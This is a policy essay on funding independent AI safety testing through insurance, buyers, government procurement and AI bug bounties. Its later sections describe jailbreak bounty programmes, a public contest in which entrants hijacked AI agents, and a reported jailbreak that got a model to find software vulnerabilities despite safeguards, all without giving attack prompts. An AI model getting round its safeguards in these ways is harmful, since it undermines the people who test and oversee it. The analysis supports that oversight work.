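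In Germany, more than 20 entrepreneurs founded an association to inspect and insure boilers after a brewery's boiler exploded in 1865, according to Tech Policy Press. The association was closer to a mutual, an insurer that its customers own. It became the first TÜV, one of a group of inspection bodies that now also test cars and medical devices.

American car insurers set up the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety in 1959 and still fund it. The Institute crash-tests cars and publishes the ratings. A safer design reduces claims for every insurer, including those that didn't pay for the test, so it makes sense for insurers to share the cost. Because the Institute's money comes from insurers, carmakers can't punish it for a poor rating by withdrawing funding.

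Trout and colleagues report that the risk of serious injury or death in a rollover was 27% lower in cars from model years 2010–2016 than in those from 1995–1999. They attribute much of the improvement to design changes that the Institute's ratings prompted. Regulation and technology also improved over that period, so it is uncertain how much the ratings contributed.

The Institute can usually buy the cars it tests from a dealer. An insurer can't buy an unreleased frontier model, so it would still need the developer's permission to test one, unless it made access a condition of cover.

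### The AI insurance market

AIUC is the clearest attempt to copy UL for AI. It launched publicly in July 2025 with $15 million from investors including Ben Mann, a co-founder of Anthropic, according to Fortune (2025). Its standard, AIUC-1, applies to AI agents that businesses use or sell. To be certified, an agent must reach set scores in tests that evaluators repeat every quarter. AIUC also revises the standard every quarter. An audit includes more than 5,000 simulated attacks, according to Agent Insured, a commercial site.

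TBPN Digest's *AIUC launches the world's first AI insurance policy with ElevenLabs* (2026) reports that AIUC insured an AI agent from ElevenLabs, a company that makes AI voices. The policy covers leaked data and financial losses from hallucinations, which are false statements a model presents as fact.

The company that wants the certificate probably pays for AIUC's tests, either directly or through its premium, though this isn't clear. Traditional insurers back AIUC's policies. If those insurers pay the claims while AIUC earns fees for certificates and sales, AIUC would lose much less from a lenient test than the argument assumes. It would still have some reason to be careful, since insurers could stop backing it after heavy losses.

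Other companies also sell AI liability cover. Insure Your Agent, another commercial site, reports that Armilla offers up to $25 million per organisation, and that HSB (the Hartford boiler company's current name) launched cover for small and medium businesses in March 2026. The highest limit Trout and colleagues found for a standalone AI policy was $50 million.

#### Exclusions

Many insurers are trying to avoid AI losses instead of learning to measure them. Since January 2026, a standard form has let American insurers exclude injury and property damage caused by generative AI from general liability policies, as Rosanes explains in *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply*. S&P Global cites a report that AIG, W. R. Berkley and Great American asked regulators for permission to limit their liability for AI claims.

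Trout and colleagues estimated in March 2026 that over 90% of insurers' AI exposure was still in ordinary policies that don't mention AI. An insurer won't pay to test for a risk it hasn't noticed it covers, so excluding AI from these policies may be a useful first step if insurers then sell separate cover for it. But an insurer that excludes AI and doesn't sell separate cover has no reason to test it.

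#### Products or frontier models?

The new policies mainly cover products built on frontier models. AIUC-1 has no requirements for the companies that supply the underlying models. Trout and colleagues recommend that, for now, insurers exclude losses caused by failures in those models, because one flaw could lead to claims from thousands of customers at once. They estimate that three developers supply the models for more than 80% of deployments.

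This exclusion is prudent, but it removes a potentially strong reason to test frontier models. An insurer with 100 customers using the same model could buy one $273,000 assessment for $2,730 per customer. If it doesn't cover that model's failures, it has much less to gain from the results.

Frontier developers also need insurance. Trout (2026) writes in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* that OpenAI and Anthropic can't buy enough cover even for their current lawsuits. In 2025, Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a copyright case, 30 times the $50 million limit. A test for hacking ability wouldn't have prevented that loss, so an insurer that covered Anthropic might spend its money on copyright lawyers before paying for testing.

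### What a test is worth to an insurer

Suppose 100 companies each apply for $5 million of AI cover at a premium of $30,000 a year, the middle of the price range that Agent Insured gives for such a policy. Ten of the companies have badly designed agents and each face a 5% chance of a full $5 million loss during the year. The other 90 each face a 0.2% chance.

The insurer can't tell risky applicants from the rest without a test. An accurate test identifies eight of the ten risky applicants, and a lenient one identifies four. The insurer refuses to cover the applicants the test identifies.

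| | No test | Lenient test | Accurate test |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Risky applicants refused | 0 | 4 | 8 |
| Premiums | $3,000,000 | $2,880,000 | $2,760,000 |
| Expected claims | $3,400,000 | $2,400,000 | $1,400,000 |
| Expected profit before testing costs | −$400,000 | $480,000 | $1,360,000 |

The accurate test is worth $880,000 more to the insurer than the lenient one. False alarms would also cost it money, because each safe customer brings in an expected profit of $20,000. The insurer therefore wants a test that neither passes unsafe customers nor fails safe ones, unlike a developer that prefers good news or a donor that prefers alarming findings.

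The accurate test is worth $1.76 million more than no test, or $17,600 per applicant. That $17,600 could pay for a largely automated test of a customer service agent, but it would cover only about 6% of the $273,000 assessment.

#### Competition between insurers

The example assumes that a refused company can't go to a less careful insurer. Cyber insurance, which covers losses from hacking and data breaches, suggests it often can. Trout and colleagues argue that competition kept insurers from demanding basic precautions, such as a second login step, until ransomware claims surged in 2020 and 2021. Insurers then raised prices sharply. They did learn from the claims, but only after heavy losses.

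Careful insurers also seem to do better. Among large American cyber insurers, the gap between the best and worst quartiles in the share of premiums spent on claims widened from 53 percentage points in 2019 to 74 in 2020. This fits the idea that better customer selection and safety requirements helped limit claims when attacks increased, though some insurers may just have been lucky.

#### Accurate but secret results

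An insurer may want an accurate test but not want anyone else to see the result. Liability insurance pays when a policyholder is legally responsible for harm, so the insurer can save money by preventing the harm or by making the policyholder's responsibility harder to prove. Trout notes that some cyber insurers have provided lawyers who, to avoid creating evidence of negligence, stopped outside investigators from sharing their findings even with the policyholder.

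An insurer that paid for a frontier model assessment might demand that the results stay confidential. The developer would learn about any danger the assessment found, but the public might not. Laws that require developers to disclose serious incidents would reduce this problem by leaving less to gain from hiding them.

### Disasters larger than the policy

The insurer's incentive is much weaker when a disaster could cost far more than the policy would pay. Suppose a frontier model has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing $100 billion in damage, and a yearly $273,000 assessment would lead its developer to halve that chance. The assessment would prevent an average of $50 million in damage a year. But an insurer whose policy pays at most $50 million would save an average of only $25,000 a year, so it wouldn't pay for the assessment.

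The insurer would break even at a limit of $546 million. That is about 11 times today's highest limit, though less than the full cost of the disaster. If the chance of disaster were 1 in 10,000, the break-even limit would be almost $5.5 billion.

Raising the limit helps only up to the amount the insurer can pay. An insurer with $10 billion in capital would go bankrupt in the $100 billion disaster whether its limit was $10 billion or $100 billion, so the $90 billion it couldn't pay wouldn't affect its decisions. Capital rules typically require insurers to hold enough to survive a loss expected once in 200 years, so an insurer could comply and still be unable to pay for a disaster expected once in 1,000 years.

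Insurers would also learn little from claims. An insurer that skipped the tests would probably collect premiums for decades without a disaster, and in the meantime it would look more profitable than a careful competitor.

#### Can anyone measure the risk?

The 1 in 1,000 figure is invented, and a real insurer would struggle to find a better one. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) explains that engineers can usually list the ways a nuclear plant or aircraft might fail, then estimate how likely each one is. Nobody can make a comparable list for frontier models, because they do so many things in so many settings.

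Trout is more optimistic because nuclear insurers made good estimates with very little data. They expected a serious incident about once in every 400 years of a reactor's operation, which turned out to be roughly right. A government report from the time estimated once in every 20,000 years. The example is encouraging, but reactors change slowly, while a developer might replace a frontier model before an insurer has worked out its risk.

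### Proposed remedies

#### Compulsory cover

*Insuring Emerging Risks from AI* (Weil, Pistillo and colleagues, 2024) recommends compulsory insurance for certain uses of AI and strict liability for some harms, meaning a company would be responsible even if nobody could prove it was careless. Strict liability would give insurers less to gain from hiding evidence of negligence. Compulsory insurance would make an insurer's refusal to insure much more powerful, because a developer that failed the test might be unable to release its model.

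If a law required only $50 million of cover, insurers would have little reason to test for disasters, but if it required $10 billion, developers might be unable to find an insurer. Trout suggests that the government could then more or less force insurers to provide cover through a joint company. That would solve the shortage, but if the company had to accept every developer, it could only charge risky developers more, not refuse them.

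#### A mutual owned by developers

Trout would prefer frontier developers to form a mutual and insure each other. American nuclear plant owners did this after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. They combined their mutual with inspections by other operators, and safer plants paid lower premiums.

A mutual would give each developer a strong reason to want its competitors tested properly, because the developer would have to help pay for their disasters. But the developers would own the body that hires the evaluators, and they all have an interest in avoiding embarrassing public reports. They might also refuse to let a body owned by their competitors examine an unreleased model. An independent board and outside evaluators would help, but a mutual with about six members would have trouble standing up to the largest one.

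#### Public backing

Governments can cover losses too large for insurers and the industry. Under the American system for nuclear accidents, private insurers pay roughly the first $500 million, the industry jointly pays about $13 billion more, and the government covers losses beyond that. If AI developers were jointly responsible for a $13 billion share, halving the chance of disaster in the earlier example would save them about $6.5 million a year, enough to pay for 23 of the $273,000 assessments. Developers would therefore still have a reason to pay for tests even if the government covered most of the damage.

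Public backing could also make developers less careful if they paid too little for it. Trout and colleagues cite evidence that this happened with American terrorism insurance, which the government subsidises. They suggest that a government could require AI developers to take security measures and pay premiums in return for its support. It could also require independent testing, though it could impose that requirement, or a levy, without insuring developers at all.

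#### A jointly funded testing body

Insurers could start much smaller, by sharing the cost of testing. Trout and colleagues want them to fund an AI research body like the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, and Brundage and colleagues want them to help pay for public assessments of auditors' work. If 20 insurers split the cost of a $273,000 assessment, each would pay $13,650. They could test publicly available models without a developer's permission, and the results would help them set premiums for the products they already insure.

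## Can customers and government buyers pay for testing?

Customers already pay to find out how well a model does their own work, but they have little reason to pay for tests of whether it endangers other people. A government can make its suppliers pay for tests, as the United States does for cloud security. So far, governments have mostly used this power to check the services they buy.

### What a buyer wants to know

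Suppose an insurance company wants a model to process 100,000 claims a year, and each mistake costs $50 to fix. It hires Alder, the imaginary evaluator, to compare two models. One gets 3% of claims wrong and the other 5%. If Alder recommends the worse one, the company will spend an extra $100,000 a year fixing 2,000 more mistakes. It will probably notice within months and hire someone else next time, so Alder has good reason to be accurate.

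Buyers don't always want accurate results, though. A manager who has already chosen a model may hope for a result that justifies the choice, and investors who paid for credit ratings had biases of their own. *Vals AI*, a profile by the private-company research firm Sacra, suggests that software companies that build on frontier models need outside tests to help sell their products. A company that pays for a test to show customers the result has much the same reason as a developer to want a favorable one.

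Buyers also need tests that match their own use. Kalkar and colleagues point out that one company may use a model to draft emails while another uses it to screen job applicants, and that perhaps only the screening needs an independent evaluation. They argue that a finding from one setting shouldn't automatically apply to another. But developers rarely give companies that adopt AI the information they would need to test it thoroughly.

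### The free-rider problem

A buyer will pay for a test of its own claims process because the result is of little use to anyone else. Tests of the underlying model are harder to fund because thousands of customers benefit from the same result, and each can wait for another to pay.

Suppose 2,000 companies let the same model read their customers' emails. There is a 1% chance that the model has a flaw that would let an attacker steal the emails, which would cost each company $100,000. A $273,000 assessment would have a 50% chance of finding the flaw in time to fix it.

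| | Amount |
|---|---:|
| Expected gain to one company (1% × 50% × $100,000) | $500 |
| Expected gain to all 2,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Cost of the assessment | $273,000 |
| Cost per company if all share it equally | $136.50 |

The assessment is clearly worth buying, but no company would spend $273,000 to gain $500. Each would also prefer to let the others pay.

A few large buyers could sometimes solve this problem. If ten of the companies each had 100 times as much to lose, each would gain $50,000 from the test and could pay $27,300, a tenth of its cost. But nine of them could still afford the test, so each might try to be the one that doesn't pay.

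An evaluator could instead pay for the assessment and sell the results. At $300 per company, it would break even if 910 of the 2,000 companies bought them. Selling results works best for rankings and comparisons, which the evaluator can keep from anyone who hasn't paid. It works less well for finding flaws, because when the developer fixes a flaw, users who paid nothing are safer too.

#### Dangers to other people

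Sharing the cost among customers doesn't help if the danger falls on other people. In the earlier insurance example, a yearly $273,000 assessment would prevent an average of $50 million in damage. If all of that damage fell on outsiders, the 2,000 customers would have no financial reason to pay for the assessment, even if they were perfectly organised.

Some customers might also be harmed by other people's use of a model. A bank that uses a model has good reason to worry that criminals will use the same model to attack banks. But refusing to buy the model wouldn't protect the bank, because the criminals could still use it. The bank might therefore support public testing, even though its purchasing department would have little use for the results.

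Buyers may even want a dangerous ability. A security company that looks for weaknesses in its clients' networks needs a model that is good at hacking, so an alarming test result may make it more likely to buy the model.

### What customers buy now

Vals AI, the start-up that raised $40 million in August 2026, sells tests of how well AI does professional work. According to Sacra, a customer writes a set of realistic tasks and specifies what a correct answer must include or avoid. Vals can run these tasks on a frontier model or on the customer's own application, or grade answers that the customer has already collected. It sends doubtful grades to human reviewers. Another product, Vals Smith, turns past changes to a company's software into a private coding test.

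Vals doesn't publish its prices. Customers negotiate a contract and pay partly by subscription and partly by how much they test. Artificial Analysis, a competitor that compares models' abilities, speed and cost, does publish a price. Its page *Access the world's leading insights on AI* lists a subscription for small organisations at $417 a month per user, or about $5,000 a year. A year's revenue from 55 such subscriptions would cover a $273,000 assessment but leave almost nothing for the company's other work.

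These companies have a large potential market. In *Investing in Vals*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) argue that a business which chooses the wrong model for a long task can lose thousands of dollars, time and its customers' goodwill. They compare Vals to Moody's, Standard & Poor's and Underwriters Laboratories. They have an interest in the comparison because they work for Andreessen Horowitz, the venture capital firm that led the $40 million round. The comparison is also less favourable than they seem to intend, because all three came to depend on fees from the companies they judged.

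### Buyers' money and developers' money

Commercial evaluators call themselves independent, but many sell to developers as well as to buyers. None of the companies below appears to publish how much of its income comes from each group.

| Company | Annualised revenue | Paying customers | Evidence on the split |
|---|---:|---|---|
| Arena | $100 million in June 2026 | Developers and other businesses | Developers' tests of unreleased models bring in a large share |
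| Design Arena | About $60 million in July 2026 | Mostly frontier developers | Developers' contracts drove most of the growth |
| Vals AI | Undisclosed | Developers, banks and hospital systems | None |
| Artificial Analysis | Undisclosed | Businesses and AI companies | None |

Arena, formerly LMArena, shows users two anonymous answers to the same question and asks which is better. It uses the votes to rank models publicly and sells private evaluations. Angelopoulos, Arena's chief executive, announced a revenue run rate of $100M in *$100M in eight months*. The Next Web's *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (2026) notes that customers pay for what they use, so the income may not recur. Roof and Drew, reporters at The Information, name OpenAI, Google, xAI and Microsoft as customers.

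Sacra says Arena started out selling mainly to frontier developers, and that their pre-release testing still brings in much of its revenue. Sacra also warns that Arena could lose the public's trust if people think paying customers get better rankings. That risk gives Arena a commercial reason to keep its rankings fair, but Arena would also lose a lot of money if several developers moved their testing in-house.

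Design Arena, which also runs private evaluations, seems to depend on developers even more. Sacra's *Design Arena* estimates the company's revenue at $60 million and attributes its growth mainly to contracts with frontier developers. The public uses the site for free.

Vals is harder to judge. Its chief executive writes in *Series A* (Krishnan, 2026) that revenue has grown eightfold compared with all of 2025 and that the number of customers has doubled. The average customer therefore probably pays more, but that customer could be a bank or a developer. In *Announcing Our Investment in Vals* (2026), 8VC, another of its investors, says only that both banks and developers use its tests.

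Vals AI keeps the tasks behind its published scores secret so that developers can't train on them. But it licenses a second private set to companies for internal use, with statistical evidence that results on the two sets are correlated. A bank could use the second set to check a model before buying it, but a developer may want it as practice for the test behind the published scores, if Vals licenses the set to developers.

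Artificial Analysis has a rule that AI companies can't pay for results, changes to its methods or a place on its website. It also sells them private testing and help with launches. A 2025 Artificial Analysis report advertises the launch help as a source of "independent validation". The rule should prevent a developer from buying a better score, but a developer that disliked its score could still buy these services elsewhere.

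The available evidence therefore doesn't show that buyers have replaced developers as the main source of money for commercial testing. At Arena and Design Arena, developers still seem more likely to be the main source.

### Governments as customers

Government departments that buy AI for their own use can make testing a condition of the contract. They also have a duty to protect people who never use the product, so they could reasonably ask for tests that a private customer wouldn't.

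US rules mostly cover federal agencies' own use of AI. An April 2025 memo from the White House budget office, M-25-21, requires agencies to test "high-impact" AI before using it, meaning systems that strongly influence decisions about people's rights or safety, such as who gets a benefit. An agency that can't inspect a model may test it by querying it, or give the vendor test data and collect the results. A companion memo, M-25-22, directs agencies to write contracts that let them keep checking how the system performs.

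Another memo, M-26-04, issued in December 2025, requires contracts for large language models to include commitments to truthfulness and ideological neutrality, and requires vendors to supply documents such as system cards. The three memos show that the government can set terms for developers, but none of them requires an independent assessment of whether a model could help someone attack a network or build a weapon.

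Britain and the EU don't seem to use purchasing for this purpose either. Some British government contracts require the supplier to hold a Cyber Essentials certificate, which covers basic computer security and which the supplier pays for. The European Commission has supported voluntary template contract terms for public bodies that buy AI, covering matters such as documentation, data and the buyer's right to audit the system.

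#### Tests supplied by Vals

Governments can also use tests that were built for commercial customers. Vals AI's *Vals Public Sector* says that since July 2026 the company has provided NIST with tests and data for CAISI to use on models before and after release. It is unclear whether NIST pays for them. CAISI has a small budget, so it may benefit from tests that banks and developers have already helped to fund, but it would depend on Vals to keep them secret and up to date.

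Vals also helped build a test of whether models give reliable advice about SNAP, the American food assistance programme. The test has 459 scenarios covering all 50 states, and the best model scored 77%. A state agency could easily justify paying for such a test, because bad advice would cause trouble for its staff and applicants.

#### How much power does a government buyer have?

A government's power as a customer depends on what the developer would lose by refusing. Suppose agencies spend $500 million a year with a developer that earns $70 billion, and they demand a test that would delay its next model by a month. If the delay cost the developer 10% of a month's revenue, or about $580 million, it would lose more than the agencies spend in a year. A test that took two days, or one that the developer could do after release, would be much easier to demand.

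In August 2025, OpenAI offered federal agencies its business version of ChatGPT for $1 per agency for a year, and Anthropic made a similar offer. Developers evidently value having the government as a customer for more than its immediate payments, which gives the government some extra bargaining power. But agencies buying at that price are unlikely to have budgeted $273,000 for testing.

Timing is another limit. An agency usually tests a product shortly before it starts using it, and by then the public may have had the same model for months. A purchasing test could keep a dangerous model out of a government office but couldn't undo its release.

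### FedRAMP

The Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP) shows how a government can set a standard and have vendors pay for the testing. It began in 2011 and covers cloud services, meaning software and storage that agencies use over the internet. The vendor normally chooses and pays an accredited assessor to check the service against the government's security requirements. Officials then review the evidence and decide whether the risk is acceptable. Afterwards, the vendor must keep reporting on its security and have the service reassessed regularly.

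Other agencies can reuse the result. Under a 2022 law, they should presume that an existing assessment is adequate unless they can show a need for more. If an assessment costs $500,000 and 20 agencies want the service, separate assessments would cost $10 million. A shared assessment would cost $900,000 in total, even if each agency spent $20,000 reviewing it. The vendor pays for the assessment at first but may recover the money through its prices, which spreads the cost among its customers and solves most of the free-rider problem.

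Under FedRAMP, the vendor still pays its assessor and can replace a strict one with a milder one. The government partly protects against this by accepting only accredited assessors, setting the scope and seeing the evidence. An evaluator that OpenAI or Anthropic hires privately has no such customer checking its work. Reusing one assessment across agencies can also spread a mistake, because if the first agency overlooks a weakness, the next 19 may assume that someone has already checked.

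A similar scheme for frontier models would need standards that don't exist yet and a government body that could judge the evidence. FedRAMP's process has often been slow and expensive, which makes it hard for small vendors to enter the market. A newer route, FedRAMP 20x, relies more on automated checks. These work well for questions such as whether a service encrypts its data, but less well for whether an evaluator searched hard enough for a dangerous ability.

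FedRAMP also doesn't cover the danger a product poses to outsiders. A developer could fully protect an agency's files while selling a model that helps criminals steal other people's. The government could add an assessment of dangerous capabilities to its requirements, and the vendor would have to pay for it or give up the sale. That would be a political decision to protect the public, since the agency using the product would gain little from the assessment.

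### Which tests can buyers sustain?

Buyers are most likely to pay where a missed problem would soon cost them money.

| Test | Who suffers if it misses a problem | Will buyers pay? |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on the buyer's own task | The buyer | Yes |
| Reliability after a model update | The buyer | Yes, often by subscription |
| Protection of the buyer's data | The buyer and its customers | Usually, especially if a contract or insurer's certificate requires it |
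| Ability to hack other people's networks | Mostly outsiders | Some will, often because they want the ability |
| Help with biological weapons | The public | Unlikely |
| Misbehaviour of unreleased models inside a developer | The developer and the public | Unlikely, because buyers aren't using them |

The law could give buyers a financial reason to care about some of these dangers. A company that had to pay for damage its AI agent caused to others would want to know whether the agent might break into an outside system. Liability would do less to encourage testing for biological weapons risks, because the person misusing the model would probably not be a company with money to pay for the damage.

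Buyers can also fund public tests without meaning to. Vals has released tests of what it calls frontier risk, including a new hacking test, and Sacra describes Vals's public tests as a way to win the trust of paying customers. A bank's subscription may help fund a hacking test that the bank would never have commissioned. But the sums could be small. An evaluator that spent 5% of its $20 million in sales on such tests would have $1 million a year for them, enough for three of the $273,000 assessments. It would probably choose tests that attract customers' attention over ones whose results only a biologist or a government would read.

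## What do bug bounties and paid red-teaming reward?

A bug bounty is a reward a company pays outsiders for reporting a valid flaw. Alder, the imaginary evaluator, expected to lose $200,000 by confirming a problem, whereas a bounty hunter is paid only for reporting one. Bounties therefore avoid the main drawback of letting developers hire their own evaluators. But they give the developer only a list of flaws, which is much less than an assessment of how safe the model is.

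Bounties are one way to pay for red-teaming, which means attacking a system to find its weaknesses before a real attacker does.

| Payment | When the tester earns money | What it encourages |
|---|---|---|
| Bounty | When the developer accepts a flaw as valid | Finding flaws that clearly qualify, before anyone else does |
| Contest prize | When the tester beats other entrants | Doing whatever the scoring rules count |
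| Hourly fee or contract | Whether or not the tester finds anything | Doing whatever will win the next contract |

A red team's chances of being rehired depend on what the client wants. A developer that wants to fix its model before release will probably rehire a team that finds serious flaws, but one that wants a reassuring paragraph in its system card may prefer a team that finds none.

### Current programmes

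OpenAI and Anthropic run separate bounties for software flaws and for jailbreaks, which are techniques for getting around a model's safeguards.

| Programme | Top reward | What qualifies | Who can take part |
|---|---:|---|---|
| OpenAI security | About $172,000 with bonuses | Software flaws in ChatGPT, Codex and other products | The public |
| OpenAI safety | Unclear | Harmful actions by AI agents, leaks of company secrets, ways around account restrictions | The public |
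| OpenAI biology | $50,000 | Universal jailbreaks | Accepted applicants |
| Anthropic model safety | $35,000 | Universal jailbreaks on biological threats | Accepted applicants |
| Anthropic cyber jailbreaks | Unclear | Jailbreaks of Fable 5 that help with hacking | Security researchers |

A universal jailbreak is a single technique that gets harmful answers to a wide range of questions. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) offered $25,000 for the first universal jailbreak prompt that got the model to answer all the programme's five biology questions in a new chat without triggering moderation. OpenAI's *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025) used ten questions and offered another $10,000 to the first team that got answers to all of them with several prompts. In July 2026, OpenAI (2026) made the programme permanent and doubled the main reward to $50,000. It may pay smaller amounts for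 partial success, at its discretion.

Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026) gives participants free access to a version of its latest model with the safeguards on. It pays more for harmful answers that are more detailed and accurate. Anthropic's top reward for universal jailbreaks has risen from $15,000 in 2024 to $25,000 in 2025 and $35,000 now. The increases may mean the safeguards have become harder to beat, or just that Anthropic cares more about failures in newer models.

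#### Secrecy

Both jailbreak programmes require a non-disclosure agreement. Anthropic lets participants reveal that the programme exists and that they belong to it. They need permission to describe a jailbreak, even one that Anthropic has already fixed, but Anthropic can publish whatever participants submit.

Some of this secrecy is reasonable, since a published jailbreak might help someone build a weapon. But it also stops testers from showing outsiders a finding that the developer wrongly rejected. Anthropic's security bounty has looser rules, which support a researcher's right to publish a software flaw after coordinating the timing and receiving Anthropic's written confirmation.

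#### Public contests

Gray Swan, an AI security company, ran a large public contest with the UK's AI Security Institute in spring 2025. Entrants competed for about $170,000 in prizes by trying to make 22 AI agents break their rules. They made about 1.8 million attempts, of which more than 60,000 succeeded. The organisers published overall results that show how many attacks failed as well as how many worked, which bounty programmes rarely disclose.

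The prize money came to less than $3 per successful attack. That is cheap, but many of the attacks probably exploited similar weaknesses, and entrants had a reason to repeat a method that worked. An outside organiser can at least choose the targets and judge the entries, whereas a developer running its own bounty programme does both itself.

### What a tester can expect to earn

A tester's expected hourly pay is the chance of success multiplied by the reward, divided by the hours of work. In the next table, the chances, the hours and the reward for the minor flaw are invented. The hourly fee is $100, the rate assumed for outside experts in the earlier budget.

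| Work | Reward | Chance of success | Hours | Expected pay per hour |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Universal jailbreak | $50,000 | 5% | 100 | $25 |
| Critical software flaw | $30,000 | 10% | 60 | $50 |
| Minor flaw that is quick to show | $1,000 | 50% | 4 | $125 |
| Contract work | $100 an hour | Certain | Any | $100 |

A tester who plans to spend 100 hours on a universal jailbreak would need a 20% chance of winning OpenAI's $50,000, or a 29% chance of winning Anthropic's $35,000, to expect as much money as the contract pays. Reporting the minor flaw pays best in this example, although the developer would learn much less from it.

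Competition lowers the expected pay further if only the first success is paid, as under the original GPT-5.5 terms. Suppose ten equally good testers each have a 20% chance of finding a universal jailbreak in 100 hours. Each has about a 9% chance of being first, so the expected pay falls from $100 an hour to about $45.

Actual pay can be lower still. In February 2025, Anthropic invited the public to attack new safeguards for a week. It reported that 339 people spent about 3,700 hours on the challenge and that it paid the winners $55,000 in total, or about $15 per hour worked. Most participants got nothing. Many presumably took part out of curiosity or to build a reputation, so a developer can get a lot of cheap work from them, but it can't count on them to spend months on a tedious problem.

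A bounty can also fund only a limited amount of searching. If a jailbreak took more than 500 hours to find, a tester would earn more from the $100-an-hour contract, even if success were certain. A government planning an attack might be willing to pay for 5,000 hours.

### Which flaws does this leave unsought?

Bounty hunters have no financial reason to look for flaws that the rules exclude. For example, Anthropic's model safety bounty covers only biological threats. The public programmes also don't cover models that a developer uses only internally.

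The rules can also exclude attacks that work only occasionally. OpenAI (2026) pays for an attack that hijacks a user's AI agent through text the agent reads, but only if the attack works at least 50% of the time. This threshold saves its staff from investigating flukes. But if an attack works 10% of the time and someone tries it on 20 similar users, there is an 88% chance at least one attempt succeeds.

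OpenAI's safety bounty excludes ordinary jailbreaks. It may reward flaws outside its listed categories if they lead directly to harm and have "actionable, discrete remediation steps". A faulty permission setting is more likely to meet these conditions than a general tendency to deceive people, which might take months of research to demonstrate and have no known fix. A contractor paid by the hour could do that research if the developer agreed to the scope.

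#### A narrow flaw with large consequences

A bounty for universal jailbreaks gives testers little reason to report narrower ones, even though a narrow one can have serious consequences. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), researchers at Amazon found a way to get Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards. The June export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 came after the US government learned of their report, although nobody had found a universal jailbreak. Anthropic suspended both models for all users and restored general access to Fable 5 on 1 July.

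Anthropic argues that the finding was minor because weaker models could identify the same vulnerabilities. It has since drafted a severity scale for hacking-related jailbreaks and opened a bounty-style programme for reporting them. Anthropic scores each jailbreak on how much it adds to an attacker's existing tools, how many tasks it works on, how easy it is to turn into an attack, and how easy it is to obtain. A jailbreak that adds nothing to those tools gets the lowest rating, whatever its other scores.

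By Anthropic's account, the Amazon finding might well get that rating. The rating may reflect the danger accurately, since government testers agreed that Fable 5's safeguards were very strong. But testers deciding what to look for would learn from it that the developer placed little value on a finding that alarmed the government.

The scale slightly limits Anthropic's discretion. Staff can raise the level that the scores produce, for instance if no quick fix exists, but they can't lower it. Anthropic still assigns the scores, and the published draft doesn't link them to payments.

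### When nobody claims the prize

An unclaimed prize may mean that the model is secure, that few people tried, or that someone found a flaw and preferred to use or sell it. To tell these apart, readers would need to know at least how many hours skilled testers spent looking.

Value the Markets' *Anthropic Addresses Jailbreak Claims Against Claude Fable 5 AI Model* reports that outside bounty testers spent over 1,000 hours on Fable 5 before its launch without finding a universal jailbreak. Suppose one existed that took testers 500 hours to find on average, and they were equally likely to find it in any hour. They would then miss it in 1,000 hours about 14% of the time. If it took 5,000 hours on average, they would miss it about 82% of the time. The result is therefore good evidence against a universal jailbreak that is easy to find, but weak evidence against one that is hard to find.

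Anthropic's earlier tests show why one programme's failure to find a jailbreak shouldn't be treated as proof that an approach is unbreakable. Before the company's public challenge in 2025, 183 invited testers had spent an estimated 3,000 hours on a prototype of the same type of safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak. During the public challenge, someone found one within a week. The two systems were different, and the later one refused fewer harmless requests, so this doesn't prove that the first group missed something.

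A client can learn more from a failed search under a contract than under a bounty, because it can pay the testers to record every method they tried and how long they spent on each. A bounty hunter who fails has no reason to record any of this.

### Lessons from software security

Software companies have paid bounties for decades. Freedom to Tinker's report on a 2024 workshop notes that software security had bounties, reporting systems and legal protection for outside testers, and that general-purpose AI still lacked them. The new programmes have partly filled that gap.

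#### Reward size

In November 2026, OpenAI raised its top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses, for exceptional critical findings (Pogorelec, 2026, *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*). The midpoints of its reward ranges for medium, high and critical flaws more than quadrupled on average, according to Clubic's *Jusqu'à 172 000 dollars pour découvrir une faille dans ChatGPT*. In OpenAI's example, the reward for a flaw that lets an attacker take over an account with one click rose from $6,500 to $51,577.

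Punto Informatico's *OpenAI aumenta i premi per la scoperta delle vulnerabilità* reports that OpenAI's old rewards for finding vulnerabilities were low compared with competitors'. One group of researchers received only $5,000 for a flaw that let them read private chats. Someone who wanted to misuse such a flaw could presumably have got far more for it.

Larger rewards may not produce many more reports. *Hacking for Good* (Sridhar and Ng, 2021) used data from the bounty platform HackerOne to estimate that a 10% higher reward brought in only about 1% to 2% more valid reports. If that held for much larger increases, quadrupling rewards would bring in about 15% to 32% more. The extra money might still be worthwhile if it attracted better testers or persuaded testers to look for flaws that are harder to find, which a count of reports wouldn't show.

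#### Duplicate reports

When several people report the same software flaw, Anthropic pays only the first person whose report lets it reproduce the flaw. It also pays only one bounty for several flaws with the same underlying cause. Without these rules, friends could share a discovery and all claim the reward, or one person could split a discovery into ten reports and claim a reward for each.

Testers can't see what others have submitted, so they may spend weeks on a flaw and earn nothing because someone else reported it first. This encourages them to submit early instead of investigating how far the problem extends. OpenAI's 15% bonus for high-quality reports offsets this slightly, but on a $30,000 reward the bonus is only $4,500, which a tester could easily lose by taking another week.

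Duplicate reports are also more useful than the payment rules reflect, because if five people independently find the same flaw, a criminal could probably find it too. A developer could pay later finders a small amount for this information if it could tell that they had worked separately.

#### Poor AI-written reports

AI has made it very easy to write a convincing report about a flaw that doesn't exist. In January 2026, the maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, ended its bug bounty because of a growing number of unreliable reports, some written with AI. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the project, said less than 5% of reports in 2025 described a real vulnerability, down from more than 15% in earlier years.

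If each report takes three hours to check at $100 an hour, a programme where 15% of reports identify a real flaw spends $2,000 on checking for each one it finds. At 5%, it spends $6,000. For a small project, checking can cost more than the rewards.

Anthropic requires a working demonstration and may close false, AI-written reports without paying for them. This should work fairly well for software, where a demonstration either succeeds or doesn't. A report that a model gave dangerous biological advice is harder to check, because the developer may need a biologist to judge whether the advice is accurate. This difficulty is one reason to admit only selected applicants, though selection also excludes capable people the developer doesn't know.

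### Should an independent verifier earn more for finding more failures?

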